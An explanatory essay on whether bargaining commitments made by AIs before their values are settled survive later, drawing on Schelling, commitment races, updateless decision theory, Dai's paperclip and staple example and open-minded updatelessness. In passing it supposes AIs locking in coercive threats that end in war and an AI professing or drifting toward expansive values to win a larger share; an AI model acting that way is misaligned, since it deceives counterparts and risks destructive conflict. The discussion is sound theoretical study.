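# Whether a bargaining commitment made before an agent's values are settled survives once they are

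## Committing to a bargaining rule before knowing one's values

A bargaining rule is a policy, fixed in advance, for what to demand of another party, what to accept, and what to do if bargaining fails. An agent makes a precommitment when it adopts such a rule to govern its later choices. Unions, governments and house buyers often precommit, but they usually know what they want. The case is harder when an AI or a civilization is still working out what it values but commits to a rule anyway to keep rivals from profiting from its indecision. It is then unclear whether the agent will keep the rule once its values are settled, and whether its rivals will believe in the meantime that it will. Writers on advanced AI have taken up both questions, drawing on older work in game theory, macroeconomics and decision theory.

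Suppose a group of countries builds an AI and puts it in charge of their claim to the matter and energy of a nearby star system. The AI has not decided what to use the system for, and expects to need decades to decide. On one view it takes seriously, more flourishing lives are always better, so it should want as much of the system as it can get. On another, a third of the system would be enough for everything worth doing. A rival AI already knows that it wants to compute digits of pi, and every extra kilogram of computer helps. If the two cannot agree on how to divide the system, they will fight and destroy nearly all of it. The rival can announce its terms today, but the first AI does not yet know which terms would suit it. If it waits until it knows, the rival may by then refuse to change its terms.

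### Chicken and the power to bind oneself

The game of Chicken shows why committing first can help. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, the driver who goes straight scores 1 and the one who swerves scores −1. Both score 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. Each wants to go straight if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will go straight, so the payoffs don't settle who gives way. Then one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see. He can now swerve and score −1 or go straight and score −10, so he swerves, and she wins because she gave up her own ability to swerve. He doesn't need to be certain that her wheel is gone. If he thinks she would swerve if she still had it, he does better to swerve once he puts the chance that it is gone above one in ten.

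Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, worked out the logic of such moves for bargaining in general. His example was two dynamite trucks meeting on a road wide enough for one. Most bargains have a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Each side would accept a worse deal within that range rather than none, and the other knows it, so the situation alone does not determine which deal they reach. Schelling wrote that "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" can determine it.

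His main example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, since the seller knows he would pay $20,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. A board of directors could get the same result by sending an agent with authority to spend $16,000 and then not meeting again for several months, which would leave the agent unable to offer more.

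Schelling also described how these moves can fail. If the seller doesn't see the commitment, it restricts the buyer without helping him. The seller may also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. And if the two bargain by post, each may sign a binding offer before reading the other's, and they may lose a sale they both wanted.

An agent can use a commitment to protect itself from threats as well as to extract concessions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of a newer decision theory, Wolfgang Schwarz recalls the standard case of blackmail. The victim would rather pay hush money than have his secret revealed, and the blackmailer threatens him because she knows this. If she knew he would refuse whatever the consequences, she would leave him alone. The deliberating AI might want a rule that deters such threats before it has any idea what it would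 use the star system for.

### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, every party has a reason to be first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can push agents to commit before they have thought enough. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, even those created purely to extract something from it, unless its reputation is worth more. When two such agents meet, the one that has committed can largely dictate to the one that has not.

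An agent commits "first" here if it binds itself before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. The order matters because an agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. This makes thinking risky: the longer an agent studies its rivals, the more of their commitments it has to take as given. All the agents would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

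Kokotajlo gives an example of early commitment going wrong, in which two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When the two AIs meet years later, they go to war.

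The star system shows how small the difference can be. Suppose the deliberating AI settles on the modest view, and so values every kilogram up to a third of the system equally and the rest not at all. The Nash solution then gives it a third of the system and the rival two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it a quarter and the rival three quarters, so each gets three quarters of the most it could have had. If the deliberating AI has committed to the Nash solution and the rival to Kalai-Smorodinsky, they fight over a twelfth of the system.

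Kokotajlo argues that even a competent AI could lock in a plainly dangerous commitment, because the pressure to commit comes early, before the AI knows enough to see the mistake. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but people can hardly bind themselves for life, while an AI could do so by altering its code, and he doubts that reputation would restrain AIs as much. He bases this on argument rather than observation and labels his claims "weakly held". The risk depends heavily on whether capable AIs will be consequentialists in his narrow sense. An agent that cares whether a threat was created to exploit it is harder to coerce, and rivals have less to gain from racing to commit before it does. Still, an AI that is deliberating about its values has more to lose from haste than most agents, since it has not yet worked out its own aims.

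### Three ways a rule can last

Suppose the deliberating AI commits anyway. What happens to the rule afterwards depends on what holds it in place.

One answer uses the AI safety concept of reflective stability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, given a choice of how to build a successor or modify its own code, it would build only a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. An AI that values only paperclips is stable in this way, because a successor with other aims would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected payoff clears some threshold, is not stable in this way. It would approve of another satisficer, but it may also approve of a maximizer, because it expects the maximizer's results to clear the threshold too. By extension, a bargaining rule is reflectively stable if the agent,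 free to change it and thinking well, would keep it.

That definition requires the agent to be free to change the rule, because a rule can also last without that freedom. A rule is reflectively stable only when the settled agent sees that it could drop the rule and keeps it because it agrees with the rule. The agent may instead want to drop the rule but have no means of doing so, like the agent whose board will not meet, or be able to drop it only by taking a loss it is unwilling to accept, like the buyer with his bet. A rule that the later agent cannot change, or can change only at a large loss, is hard-coded, whatever the later agent thinks of it.

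A penalty is the weakest of these ways to bind an agent whose values are still changing, because a penalty large enough to deter the agent when it commits may be too small once its values have settled. The $5,000 bet binds the buyer because he stands to gain at most $4,000 by breaking it. If he came to value the house at $30,000, he would rather pay $22,000 for it and lose the bet than go without the house.

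Evidence on whether language models keep their preferences is limited. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) reports preliminary evaluations in which larger and more capable frontier models tended to have less stable preferences. Those evaluations did not concern bargaining rules, and the models are now two years old, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable system will keep the preferences it started with.

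### Time inconsistency and updateless agents

An agent can have reason to abandon its own rule even if its values never change. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner, free to choose again later with the same goals, would depart from it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once houses are built, it would prefer to protect them with dams and levees. Even if it announces that it will never do so, people can foresee that it will want to, so they build houses and the government then builds the dams and levees.

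In their two-period version, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, citizens make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well things go for society. Citizens choose x₁ with an eye to what π₂ will be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given. A government that could bind itself at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, which adds one term to its condition for the best policy:

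$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

The two ways of choosing agree only when this term is zero, which happens when expectations about later policy do not affect earlier behaviour or when that behaviour does not affect S. In a bargain, x₁ is the rival's decision whether to concede and π₂ is what the agent does if the rival refuses. The purpose of a bargaining rule is to influence x₁, so the term is hardly ever zero.

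The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stressed that inconsistent plans can arise even when government and citizens share the same aims and no unforeseen shock occurs. Kydland and Prescott also mention a different source of inconsistency, treated by Robert Pollak in 1968, in which successive generations have different preferences. An agent with unsettled values faces both problems. When the time comes to keep its commitment, it can no longer influence its rival's earlier decision, and it may no longer have the aims it had when it made the commitment.

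Some decision theorists have tried to design agents that avoid the first of these problems. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of knowledge, even after it has learned more. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) and applied it to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads keeps its money. But a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average when judged before the toss, so the updateless agent pays.

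The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a case closer to bargaining. Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount anyway. Carrying out the threat now would only leave her worse off. An updateless Alice still does it, provided that people seldom steal from someone with her policy, so that she rarely has to carry out the threat. An Alice who decided afresh each time would let the theft go, but she might well have wished beforehand that she were updateless. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, treats that as a defect, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent.

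An updateless agent can still learn. In the discussion under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that a policy can contain any number of conditions, but he worries that the agent must choose them before it has thought much about anything, and that agents who start from different beliefs will choose different conditions and come into conflict. Kokotajlo had already compared going updateless to making many commitments at once.

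Another participant in that discussion returned to Chicken to illustrate the dilemma. If a player's opponent would yield to a machine that always goes straight, the player should become such a machine. If the player would also yield to such a machine, its opponent has the same incentive to become one. But a player that refuses to yield to such a machine has more or less become one, and crashes when it meets another.

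Dai's proposal does not address the added difficulty of unsettled values. His algorithm includes a utility function from the start, which the agent uses to rank policies. An agent that does not know its values has no single function to use. It would have to weigh the different sets of values it might come to hold, and once it holds only one of them, it may not accept those weights.

### Fixed demands and rules with a blank in them

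The rule can partly allow for this. The deliberating AI could adopt a fixed demand, such as never taking less than half the system. Or it could commit to working out the Nash solution from whatever values it holds when the two AIs meet, and refusing anything worse. If it settles on the expansive view, both rules demand half, because both AIs then want every kilogram and the Nash solution is an even split. If it settles on the modest view, a third would be enough and the Nash rule would have it ask for that, but the fixed demand would have it risk a war for half.

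If a rule leaves the AI's values to be filled in later, the AI has less reason to object to the rule once those values are settled. But its rival has more reason for doubt, because it cannot know in advance what the AI will demand. The rival may also suspect the AI of professing expansive values to get a larger share, and the AI might even let its deliberation drift toward such values for the same reason. The AI has still committed in advance to using the Nash solution and to being willing to fight, and it may come to regret either commitment.

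### Reasons to revise

At least five things could lead a settled agent to revise its rule.

1. It learns which side of the bargain it is on. An agent that might turn out strong or weak may like a rule under which the strong share with the weak, and like it much less on finding out that it is strong.
2. It discovers a possibility it had not foreseen. A driver may commit to going straight because every opponent she can imagine would swerve, and later learn of a kind that would not.
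3. The rule has already done its work. Once Bob has stolen, the threat has had whatever effect on him it was going to have, and carrying it out is pure cost.
4. The reasoning behind its adoption was mistaken. The agent may find, say, that it miscalculated how often rivals back down, and that the rule was a bad bet from the start.
5. Its settled values object to what the rule requires. An agent that threatened to lay waste to a rival's population may conclude that doing so would be wrong, whatever the threat had gained it.

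Updateless reasoning suits an agent that has only learned how things turned out, such as which side it is on or that its threat has failed. It is less useful to an agent that has found a flaw in its original argument or whose values have changed.

A rule's credibility is the probability a rival assigns to the agent's following it when challenged, which is separate from whether the rule survives the agent's deliberation. A rival might find the rule in the deliberating AI's code and concede, even though the AI will delete the rule when it finishes deliberating a year later. Or the AI might come to fully endorse the rule and follow it into a war because the rival thought it was bluffing. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken who throws out her steering wheel on a dark road is firmly committed, but the other driver won't swerve in response to something he can't see. Hard-coding can help the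 rule both survive and be believed, since it keeps the rule in place even if the agent's settled values oppose it and gives the rival something to inspect. Without hard-coding, the rival has to guess how another mind's deliberation about values will turn out.

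## Learning which side of the bargain one is on: the paperclip and staple makers

Wei Dai's thought experiment in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* concerns an agent that learns which side of a bargain it is on. Both agents know exactly what they want, but they lack one fact of arithmetic, which either could work out with enough computing power. Uncertainty that calculation alone would remove is called logical uncertainty.

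A paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, wakes up in control of a universe. Omega, the reliable being that sets up many puzzles of this kind, explains why. Omega calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it made a universe that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the paperclip maximizer in charge. Had the digit been even, Omega would have made a universe that can hold either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put a staple maximizer in charge. The paperclip maximizer checks the calculation and gets the same digit.

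A staple maker then asks the paperclip maker to hand over the universe. The staple maker argues that, before either of them knew the digit, the paperclip maker would have wanted a deal in which each gave the other control.

### The swap before and after the digit is known

The staple maker is right about the earlier preference. Suppose the paperclip maker once thought an odd and an even digit equally likely. If each side keeps what Omega gives it, the paperclip maker has a 50% chance of getting 10¹⁰ paperclips, or 5 × 10⁹ on average. If they swap, it has a 50% chance of getting 10²⁰, or 5 × 10¹⁹ on average, which is ten billion times as many. Swapping is better unless the paperclip maker thinks the chance of an even digit is below about one in ten billion.

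Once the paperclip maker knows that the digit is odd, it gets 10¹⁰ paperclips by keeping control and none by giving it up. The larger prize was available only if the digit was even, and the staple maker has nothing else to offer.

One participant in the discussion under Dai's post described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. These are the paperclips that the paperclip maker can expect before it knows the digit:

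| | Staple maker would hand over | Staple maker would keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maker would hand over** | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| **Paperclip maker would keep** | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |

The same figures apply to the staple maker, counted in staples. While neither agent knows the digit, each has something to offer the other. If both learn it before they make a deal, the one in control keeps its universe and the other gets nothing, so their average falls from 5 × 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10⁹. The same participant found this odd, because learning a fact had made the problem worse for the agents whichever way the fact turned out.

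All this assumes the staple maker would have handed over its universe if the digit had been even. If the staple maker would have kept its universe, the paperclip maker has no reason to agree at any stage. Participants treated this condition as part of the problem, and one said they would cooperate only with agents that shared their decision theory.

### One bit, fixed in advance

Dai leaves the question open. A reply to his post gives a reason to honour the swap, and *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) develops that reason using a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin.

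An AI has to write a successor program, and the program's gains and losses will go to the AI. The program will be able to compute a certain digit of pi that the AI cannot. Omega will ask the program for $100 if the digit is odd, and will give it $10,000 if the digit is even and the program would have paid when asked. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which takes one bit. Choosing "yes" amounts to accepting a bet on the digit at those stakes. At equal odds this is as good a bet as the one on the coin, so an AI willing to bet on digits of pi at all should write a program that pays.

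The same reasoning applies to the paperclip maker. Before it could compute the digit, the paperclip maker should have accepted if Omega had offered to replace it with an AI that would give up control.

One participant objected that the AI need not settle for a single bit, because it could tell the program to compute the digit first and act on the result. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so a program that pays only if the digit is even will never pay, and the extra instruction amounts to "no". The exchange did bring out a difference from the ordinary coin. A coin that lands heads could have landed tails, but Omega's request for money implies that the digit is odd, and so that the case in which Omega would have rewarded the program was never possible.

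The argument gives the AI a reason to write a program that pays, but it doesn't give an agent that already knows the digit and is free to choose a reason to pay. That requires the further premise that an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing. This premise is what is in question when someone asks whether a later agent will keep its rule. In the 2012 discussion, one participant called it obvious but hard to formalize, and another pointed out that it fails in a world that punishes agents for committing. The AI doesn't need the premise if it hard-codes the bit, because the program will then pay regardless of what it concludes about the digit.

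### How much ignorance to pretend to

Dai asks how far back the paperclip maker should look if it accepts that it should act on the deal it would have made earlier. It once did not know the millionth digit of pi, but a less developed version would not have known the first digit either, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If it has to honour every deal that some more ignorant version would have accepted, a stranger could claim part of its universe by citing a bet it would have taken before it knew what 7 × 8 was.

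One participant proposed the programmer's state of knowledge as the cut-off, since the programmer is the first who can set the AI's policy. If the programmer did not know the millionth digit, the AI should act as if it did not know it either. This rules out deals about 1 + 1, but it makes the fate of a universe depend on whether the programmer happened to look up the digit.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a related approach using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. An early stage of the inductor, still ignorant of the relevant facts, chooses the policy that governs later choices. The designer must decide how early that stage should be. In *Two types of updatelessness*, Demski says the agent should be ignorant enough to give Omega the money, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the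 problem and acts randomly. He sees no clear line between the two.

Another objection is that an agent has no reason to defer to what it believed before it learned more. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the example of a program that has computed the digit, to which the demand to pay looks like a demand to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. If the program pays, it takes a loss to benefit copies of itself in worlds it knows are impossible. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto says he shares the intuition in favour of choosing the best policy from an earlier standpoint, but expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments. This is partly because of trapped priors, which are early beliefs that later evidence cannot correct.

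It is not clear that the deal has definite terms. To know whether the swap was fair, the paperclip maker has to ask what the staple maker would have done if the digit had been even and the staple maker had checked it. But the digit is odd, and a correct check would have shown that. One participant in the 2012 discussion suggested settling such questions by comparing the lengths of proofs. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent does not pay", Omega should treat the agent as one that pays. Another participant objected that this penalizes the agent when the digit is easy to compute. In that case there is a short proof that the digit is odd, so any conclusion can be derived quickly from "the digit is even".

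Defenders of the swap can avoid appealing to impossible worlds by considering many similar encounters instead of one. About half of such digits are odd, so an agent that always hands over does well overall. This argument depends on how Omega chose its digit. Each side had a fair chance if Omega picked a position at random, but if it searched for an odd digit, the paperclip maker was never going to receive anything. Even with a fair choice, the paperclips that justify handing over come from the other encounters, so a paperclip maker that was sure there were no others would again have to appeal to impossible worlds.

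Treutlein (2023) studies a systematic version of this idea in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. In a large enough universe, there may be similar agents with different values in places that can never affect one another. An agent that cooperates gains evidence that the others cooperate too, so all of them can expect to benefit. A paperclip maker that reasons this way gives up its universe for the sake of real paperclips elsewhere, and it still has that reason after it learns the digit.

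The discussion ended without agreement. The participant who argued most fully for keeping the universe changed sides more than once and finally admitted not knowing the right decision.

### Fixing the weights of a shared AI

The paperclip maker never made the deal, but Dai also describes a case in which the parties can make one. Two people are building an AI together and have to negotiate its goals. They do not know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them, although the answers may follow from facts they already have. They could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, but the weights will probably look wrong once they learn the answers. Or they could give the AI both functions and let it set the weights later with a formal bargaining solution.

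Suppose, using Dai's earlier numbers, that one builder wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and their AI will work in one of Omega's two universes. If they fix equal weights per item now, the AI will make whichever product it can make more of. It will make only staples if the digit is odd and only paperclips if it is even, so each builder can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ items, as with the swap. If the AI instead waits for the digit and then applies the Nash solution, with nothing for either builder if they fail to agree, it will give half the matter to each. The paperclip builder then gets 5 × 10⁹ paperclips if the digit is odd and 5 × 10¹⁹ if it is even, an average of about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. Waiting halves what each builder can expect, but neither ends up with nothing, so neither has as strong a reason to break the agreement.

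One reply applied this to a single person with conflicting values. Without logical uncertainty, the person's conflicting selves could merge into one agent with a weighted average of their goals. But the right weights may depend on facts still to be worked out, so it may be better to keep the selves separate until those facts are known.

### Rewarding the party that predicts better

In Dai's example the builders agree about the odds. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, examines what happens when they don't. Two parties with different goals and different beliefs choose a policy for a machine they will own jointly. They want the policy to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. If they share the same beliefs, a theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that the machine should maximize a weighted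 sum of their utilities with weights that never change. Critch proves that with different beliefs the machine must choose each action so as to maximize

$$w^1\,P^1(o)\,E^1[U^1]\;+\;w^2\,P^2(o)\,E^2[U^2]$$

Here w¹ and w² are the parties' starting weights, and o is everything the machine has observed so far. P¹(o) is the probability of those observations under the first party's original beliefs, given the machine's actions. E¹[U¹] is how well the first party would expect to do from here on. The machine therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and gives more priority to the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better. If the parties start with equal weights, and one assigned a probability of 60% to each of ten events that occurred while the other assigned 40%, the first of these ends up with about 58 times the other's priority.

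In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and none from no cake. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights on their utilities can achieve this. Roughly equal weights always produce an even split, and more unequal weights leave one of them with an expected utility of at most 20.

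Alice and Bob have, in effect, made a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares it to a wager on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Like the digit of pi, his birth year was fixed long before anyone bet on it, and neither party needs to care about it apart from the bet. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents a peer-reviewed version of the theorem.

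But when the robot sees a red cake, Bob gets nothing, and he would much rather go back to an even split. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, but only if both parties are still willing to keep to the contract once they know who has won its bets. The theorem identifies the policies that are efficient when the parties sign. It gives the loser no reason to stay in the agreement afterwards, and a party that expects the other to leave will not value the bet at 27.

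### Replacing the digit with unsettled values

The AI negotiating over the star system does not yet know whether decades of deliberation about its values will leave it with the modest view, on which a third of the system is enough, or the expansive view, on which more is always better. This seems much like not knowing a digit of pi. The answer may already follow from the AI's starting point, but the AI can find it only by working it out.

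One participant in the 2012 discussion made this comparison, saying that an agent that resolves logical uncertainty in effect learns what its utility function is. Critch similarly suggests that one can read the weights in his formula as probabilities about which utility function is correct, as though a single hidden fact determined both how the world works and what one ought to pursue. He calls this hidden fact a fiction and notes that people often consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" like this. He adds that a person whose weights shifted might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question.

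The comparison fails because the agents measure results differently. The paperclip maker counts paperclips both before and after it learns the digit, so it can weigh its possible loss against its possible gain in a single unit. The staple maker does the same with staples. Each prefers the swap by its own count, so nobody needs to know how many staples a paperclip is worth. The deliberating AI, however, must choose one rule for two possible sets of values. Unless the same rule is best by both, it must weigh a loss by one measure against a gain by the other.

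Suppose it thinks it will end up with the modest view with probability p. Let M(r) be the value of a rule r on the modest view and E(r) its value on the expansive view. To rank the rules, the AI needs something like

$$p\,M(r)+(1-p)\,k\,E(r)$$

where k is an exchange rate between the two. Neither view supplies k. If the AI doubled every value on the expansive view, an agent that held that view would make all the same choices as before, but the view would count for twice as much in the sum. One participant in the 2012 discussion ran into this problem while imagining Omega offering units of utility to two AIs with different goals, and broke off to ask "according to what scale???"

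### How the verdict depends on the scale

Suppose the rival will not accept a rule that depends on values it cannot check, so the AI has to make its demand now. If the AI demands a third of the system, the rival will certainly agree. If it demands half, the rival will agree with probability 5/6, and otherwise they will fight a war that leaves nothing of value. The AI thinks it is equally likely to settle on either view.

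If the modest view gets 12 points for a third of the system or more, then on that view asking for a third is worth 12 points, and holding out for half, which has a 5/6 chance of success, is worth 10. On the expansive view, holding out is better, because a 5/6 chance of half is equivalent to a sure five twelfths of the system, which is more than a third. The two views rank the options differently, so the AI has to decide how many points the expansive view should get.

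It might use a range scale, which gives each view 12 points for its best possible outcome. For the expansive view, that outcome is the whole system. Or it might use a kilogram scale, which gives each kilogram the same number of points on both views until more would add nothing on the modest view. A third of the system is then worth 12 points on either view, and the whole system is worth 36 points on the expansive view.

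| | Ask for a third | Hold out for half |
|---|---|---|
| Modest view | 12 | 10 |
| Expansive view, range scale | 4 | 5 |
| **Average, range scale** | **8** | **7.5** |
| Expansive view, kilogram scale | 12 | 15 |
| **Average, kilogram scale** | **12** | **12.5** |

On the range scale the AI should ask for a third, and on the kilogram scale it should hold out for half and accept a one-in-six chance of war. The answer changes when the whole system is worth 24 points on the expansive view. Both scales are reasonable, and the AI could not determine which to use by learning more about the star system or its rival.

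Critch's theorem does not help here, because it leaves the starting weights open. As he points out, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. The AI could instead have its two possible views bargain with each other, since multiplying one side's utilities by a constant does not change the Nash solution. If each view gets the rule it ranks lower when they fail to agree, the Nash solution is to toss a coin between the two rules. If failure to agree means war, the Nash solution is to hold out for half. The result no longer depends on the scale, but it does depend on what happens when the views fail to agree, which is hard to specify for two views that one AI might come to hold.

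Suppose the AI uses the kilogram scale, commits to holding out for half, and then settles on the modest view. The paperclip maker can look back and agree that, given what it knew then, the swap was the best way to get paperclips, but the modest AI cannot endorse its commitment in the same way. By its present values, even before it began to deliberate, holding out was worth 10 points and asking for a third was worth 12. An updateless agent that forgets only what it has since learned, and keeps its present values, would therefore drop the commitment. To endorse it, the AI would also have to go back to its earlier uncertainty about values and accept an exchange rate that its modest view gives it no reason to accept.

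## Discovering a possibility the rule did not foresee

The AI negotiating over the star system could at least list the views it might end up holding, but an agent that commits early may overlook a possibility altogether. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of such a possibility. They call this discovery awareness growth and worry that a commitment race will make it common. An early AI might bind itself before it has conceived of whole types of rival, such as those with a notion of fairness it has never encountered.

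Ordinary learning does not cover possibilities the agent had not considered. An agent that believes every opponent is type X or type Y gives the two together a probability of 1. If it later thinks of type Z, Bayes's rule leaves Z at zero, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero. The agent has to choose new starting probabilities that include Z.

### Alice and the stubborn driver

Macé and colleagues use a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly. The opponent moves first and either dares, by going straight, or swerves. Alice sees this move before making her own. She scores 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves after the opponent has dared, and −10 if they crash.

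The opponent predicts how Alice would respond, and dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare. If she would dare regardless, it swerves and she gets her best score. Alice therefore does well to commit to daring, as long as every opponent reasons this way.

Some opponents may dare whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call them crazy, but the label also covers an opponent that dares by mistake or wrongly predicts that she will swerve, so "stubborn" is a fairer word. Let p be the probability, judged before the game, that the opponent is stubborn. Alice's scores are then:

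| | Normal opponent | Stubborn opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice always dares** | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| **Alice swerves if the opponent dares** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She gets −1 against a normal opponent because the opponent foresees that she will swerve and so dares. Swerving is the better policy if p is above 1/10.

The threshold depends on how much the AI would lose by fighting compared with giving way. Suppose the AI in the star system holds the modest view, on which a third of the system is worth 12 points, a quarter is worth 9 and war is worth nothing. It has committed to the Nash solution, which gives it a third, and now discovers that some rivals will fight for the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, which gives it a quarter. If it insists on a third, it can expect 12(1 − p) points, where p is the chance that insisting leads to war. If it gives way, every rival that can predict this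 will press for the larger share, and it gets 9. It should give way only if p is above 1/4.

### Keeping or revising the commitment

Now suppose Alice has never thought of stubborn opponents. She commits to daring and is certain that her opponent will swerve, but it dares. It occurs to her only then that some opponents dare no matter what.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. It never contradicts its earlier self, but it crashes into every stubborn opponent, however common such opponents are. It may also discover a rule of the game that forbids the move it had planned, in which case the plan no longer specifies a move.

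An open-minded agent works out which policy it should have committed to at the start, had it known of every possibility it knows of now. It assigns the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with, then follows the best policy by those probabilities among those that fit what it has already done. Macé and colleagues call this version ex ante optimal.

The result depends on how Alice chooses the new probabilities, which the model leaves open. If she divides her belief evenly between the two types, p is 1/2 and daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If she thinks about how such opponents come to exist and concludes that one in fifty is stubborn, daring is worth −0.2, so she dares. Under reverse Bayesianism, a proposal from philosophy, an agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew, but this does not determine how much probability the new possibility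 should get.

Open-minded Alice still differs from a driver who reacts to what she sees. Once the opponent has dared, that driver swerves whatever p is, because crashing gives her −10 and swerving gives her −1. Alice does not treat the dare as evidence about this opponent. When p is one in fifty, she keeps daring, and a normal opponent that foresees this will swerve.

### How a normal opponent exploits the discovery

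If Alice would put p above 1/10, a normal opponent can exploit her. The opponent predicts that she will dare as long as she has thought only of normal opponents, and swerve once she has thought of stubborn ones. It also knows that its daring will make her think of stubborn ones. So it dares, and she thinks of stubborn opponents, works out that she should have planned to swerve, and swerves. She scores −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if it had expected her to ignore the discovery.

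Macé and colleagues define a second open-minded agent that avoids this. It revises its policy after a discovery unless revising would let a rival exploit it. In that case, it keeps to what it found acceptable before. In this game it keeps daring, so normal opponents swerve and stubborn ones crash into it.

When p is above 1/10, no policy in the table is both unexploitable and ex ante optimal, because only continued daring scores 0 against a normal opponent and only swerving has the best average. This conflict can arise whenever a rival can cause a discovery that changes the agent's mind in the rival's favour, and the change hurts the agent against that rival but helps it on average across all the rivals it might have met.

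Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version and accept that rivals will sometimes exploit it. A variation on their example supports this choice. Suppose Alice had read about stubborn drivers the day before the game. Her opponent's daring would then teach her nothing new, so by their definition even the unexploitable agent would plan to swerve. Normal opponents would dare, and she would score −1 against them, just as if they had given her the idea. It is hard to see why the source of the idea should decide whether she crashes.

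In the discussion of the proposal, Kokotajlo was not convinced that it deals with commitment races. He imagined a rival that threatens an open-minded agent, knowing that the threat will make the agent aware of a new possibility and that the agent will then give in. Agents could race to behave strangely to add new possibilities to one another's starting probabilities. A defender of the proposal replied that rivals gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

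The reply is sound if the agent gives the new possibility roughly the right probability. If one opponent in a hundred is stubborn but Alice puts the chance at one in two, she always swerves and averages −1, while daring would have averaged −0.1. If one in three is stubborn, daring would have averaged about −3.3, so she is right to swerve. An open-minded agent's safety therefore depends on how well it assigns probabilities, including to a possibility that a rival may have chosen to show it.

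Another participant suggested that Alice should have allowed from the start for the chance that she was wrong about her opponents. This might have made her more cautious about committing, but she can't work out from a vague allowance for error what to do once she finds a specific error.

### Reasons for an open-minded agent to close its mind

An open-minded agent could still decide to become closed-minded and fix its policy from then on. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only under at least one of three conditions:

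1. Staying open-minded takes more computation.
2. The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not currently endorse.
3. Others respond differently to an open-minded agent. They may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, for instance, which makes it a more effective commitment.

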